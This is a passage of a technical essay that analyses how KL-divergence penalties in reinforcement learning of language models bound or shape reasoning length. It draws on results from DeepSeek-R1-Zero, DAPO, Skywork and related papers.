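In the second case, a KL divergence of 6.9 nats is enough for the policy to write 10,000 tokens every time. If the reference model's probability of long outputs falls off only as a power of their length, and there is no cap on length, a policy's average output can be arbitrarily long within any positive KL budget.

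A KL budget also limits how much a policy can shorten its reasoning. If lengths are exponentially distributed, a policy that stays within 1 nat of the reference model can't bring its average length below 16% of the reference model's. The KL penalty penalizes a model for writing less than the reference model tends to, which a penalty on computation would never do.

### Totals and averages

Both bounds use the KL divergence of the whole output, which is the expected sum of the divergences at its individual tokens. In training, however, Chen and colleagues divide this sum by each output's length, and their controller also tracks a per-token average. Averaging instead of summing greatly changes how the penalty affects length.

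Suppose the reference model ends its text with probability 0.01 at each step, so its outputs average 100 tokens. Consider policies that choose words exactly as the reference model does but are less likely to stop.

| Average length (tokens) | KL of the whole output (nats) | Average KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 0.0067 |
| 10,000 | 95 | 0.0095 |
| 100,000 | 997 | 0.0100 |

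The total KL divergence grows without limit, but the average per token never exceeds 0.01005 nats, even for a policy that never stops. A penalty on the average is therefore almost the same for 10,000 tokens as for 100,000. A cap on length limits the total to the cap times the average, but with a cap of 16,000 tokens and an average of 0.01 nats, that is still 160 nats.

PPO usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token. Because this penalizes the cumulative divergence, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) suggests that it "may implicitly penalize the length of the response". GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, puts the KL term directly into the training loss. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO as averaging a per-token estimate over the length of the response. It also shows that the estimate lacks a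 correction for samples from an older version of the policy, so its gradient does not generally match the intended objective. The same β can therefore have quite different effects on length in different algorithms.

The experiments in ARES give some evidence that its adaptive KL term shortens responses. Responses became steadily shorter during training even without the KL term, but they shortened most when it was combined with the uncertainty-based reward. The KL term also changes where in a response the penalty is strongest, so its effect can't be attributed to the size of the budget alone. Average accuracy on four benchmarks with images was 53.4% with ordinary GRPO, 54.7% with the KL term, 55.2% with the uncertainty-based reward and 55.7% with both.

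In the full method, reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned model's average length on a hard mathematics competition from 17,895 tokens to 22,619 and lowered it on grade-school problems from 332 to 279. Chen and colleagues wanted this pattern, but they had also built it into the fine-tuning data and the reward.

### Length growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to write much longer reasoning while under a KL penalty. Its developers trained a base model by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it for correct answers and for following a required format. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that response length increased steadily, with the model generating hundreds to thousands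 of tokens per problem.

The KL coefficient was 0.001, and a right answer received a reward of 1. With these values, always writing 10,000 tokens in the two-length example would incur a penalty of 0.0069. An increase of more than 0.7 percentage points in the chance of a right answer would outweigh that penalty. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses, so the comparison is only approximate, but such a small penalty would rarely outweigh a real gain in accuracy.

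The developers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which divided the run into 26 periods. They explain that a policy may need to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that regular updates balance this freedom against stability. Each update also resets the measured divergence to zero. Suppose lengths follow an exponential distribution and the policy moves only 0.01 nats from its current reference in each period. Its average length could then grow by a factor of 1.148 per period, or about 36 over the whole run. The 26 divergences would add up to 0.26 nats, but the divergence from the original model would be about 32 nats. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of R1-Zero.

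A cap on response length had a more visible effect. Training at first cut off responses at 32,768 tokens. When the developers raised the cap to 65,536 at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped. The paper gives a single KL coefficient for the whole run, so a change in the penalty does not explain the jump.

The model also did not need a separate KL budget for each level of difficulty. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, the later model trained in several stages, uses fewer tokens on simple problems than on complex ones, although it still sometimes reasons for too long about simple questions.

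### Training with and without a KL term

If the penalty limits written reasoning, removing it should make responses longer, and some experiments found that it did. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a KL term significantly restricted growth in response length in the Open-Reasoner-Zero project's tests. In machine translation, *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) found that response length in runs without the penalty fell at first, then fluctuated and trended upward. However, translation quality improved a great deal before the responses grew much longer.

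*DAPO* (2025) is the best-known method without a KL term, but its results don't isolate the effect of removing the penalty. The paper argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway. With Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO reached 50% on the 2024 AIME in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's version of the same base model, which reached 47%. But DAPO also changed how it clipped updates, chose problems and treated responses that ran too long. The paper's breakdown starts from 30% with ordinary GRPO and adds these changes one at a time, but it has no step for dropping the KL term. *Re²* (2026) also found that reasoning length grew steadily under DAPO, but that alone doesn't show that the missing penalty was the cause.

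Responses also grow longer because of how GRPO averages over tokens. It divides each response's contribution by its length, which, as *BFS-PO* (2026) explains, weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth as much correction per token as one of 1,000 tokens. DAPO instead averages over all tokens in a group of responses. Its developers found that GRPO's averaging led to an unhealthy increase in length, partly because it failed to discourage gibberish and repetition.

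The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) gives a more controlled comparison. The developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL coefficient of 0.001, then continued training from the same point with a coefficient of either 0.001 or 0. With the penalty, the policy quickly moved back toward the reference model and, according to the survey, accuracy on the 2024 AIME levelled off. The coefficient was the same as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but its effect was much stronger, perhaps because the reference stayed fixed. The released Skywork models used no KL term. *iGRPO* (2026), by contrast, tried several small coefficients and found only marginal differences in performance.

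In other experiments the penalty made responses longer. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained programming models on rewards based on their own certainty instead of on tests of their code, and responses tended to collapse to shorter lengths. With one such reward, a KL coefficient of 0.005 moderately slowed the collapse, and responses at the end of training were longer than with a coefficient of 0. This fits the mathematics, because the penalty pulls the distribution of lengths toward the reference model's and so counteracts rewards that favor shorter responses as well as those that favor longer ones.

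Some training runs fail without the penalty, which makes it difficult to compare the length of reasoning with and without it. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a catastrophic failure in a trillion-parameter model trained without the penalty. The software that generated responses and the software that computed updates assigned increasingly different probabilities to the same tokens.

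Some recent models are nevertheless trained without the penalty. According to the RLHF Book lecture, the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 were trained without a KL penalty or a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version omits it.

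### Length and useful reasoning

When the penalty applies to whole outputs and the reference model stays fixed, a limit on KL divergence also limits the expected number of tokens. The limit on tokens is loose and depends on the lengths that the reference model already produces. It does not affect the computation per token or ensure that the tokens are useful.

The KL divergence can also change a lot while length stays the same. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) trained models directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Raising β made answers shorter, and so did adding a separate term for length. Models trained with the length term and a β of 0.05 or 0.01 had the same average answer length as models with a β of 0.5, but they were significantly further from the reference model and won more comparisons. KL divergence and length were only weakly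 correlated across all the runs. Developers who want shorter reasoning can also target length itself. One method described in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives correct answers less reward the longer they are relative to other correct answers to the same prompt.

Longer responses can reflect better reasoning or just repetition. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), one 7-billion-parameter model's performance more than tripled as its responses grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200. But according to the paper, unstable training can also lead a model to repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. *Ring-Zero* found that raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens made responses much longer but increased reward only marginally. Even passages that look like careful thought may not help. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that in nearly half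 of cases, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers with self-reflection were no more accurate than its answers to the same questions without it.

A KL budget doesn't distinguish useful reasoning from filler that the reference model is equally likely to write. Suppose a reference model usually writes 100 tokens, but once in 2,000 times it writes one particular 10,000-token solution, and equally often one particular 10,000-token string of filler. A policy that always writes the solution and a policy that always writes the filler each have a KL divergence of 7.6 nats from the reference model, and they do the same amount of computation.
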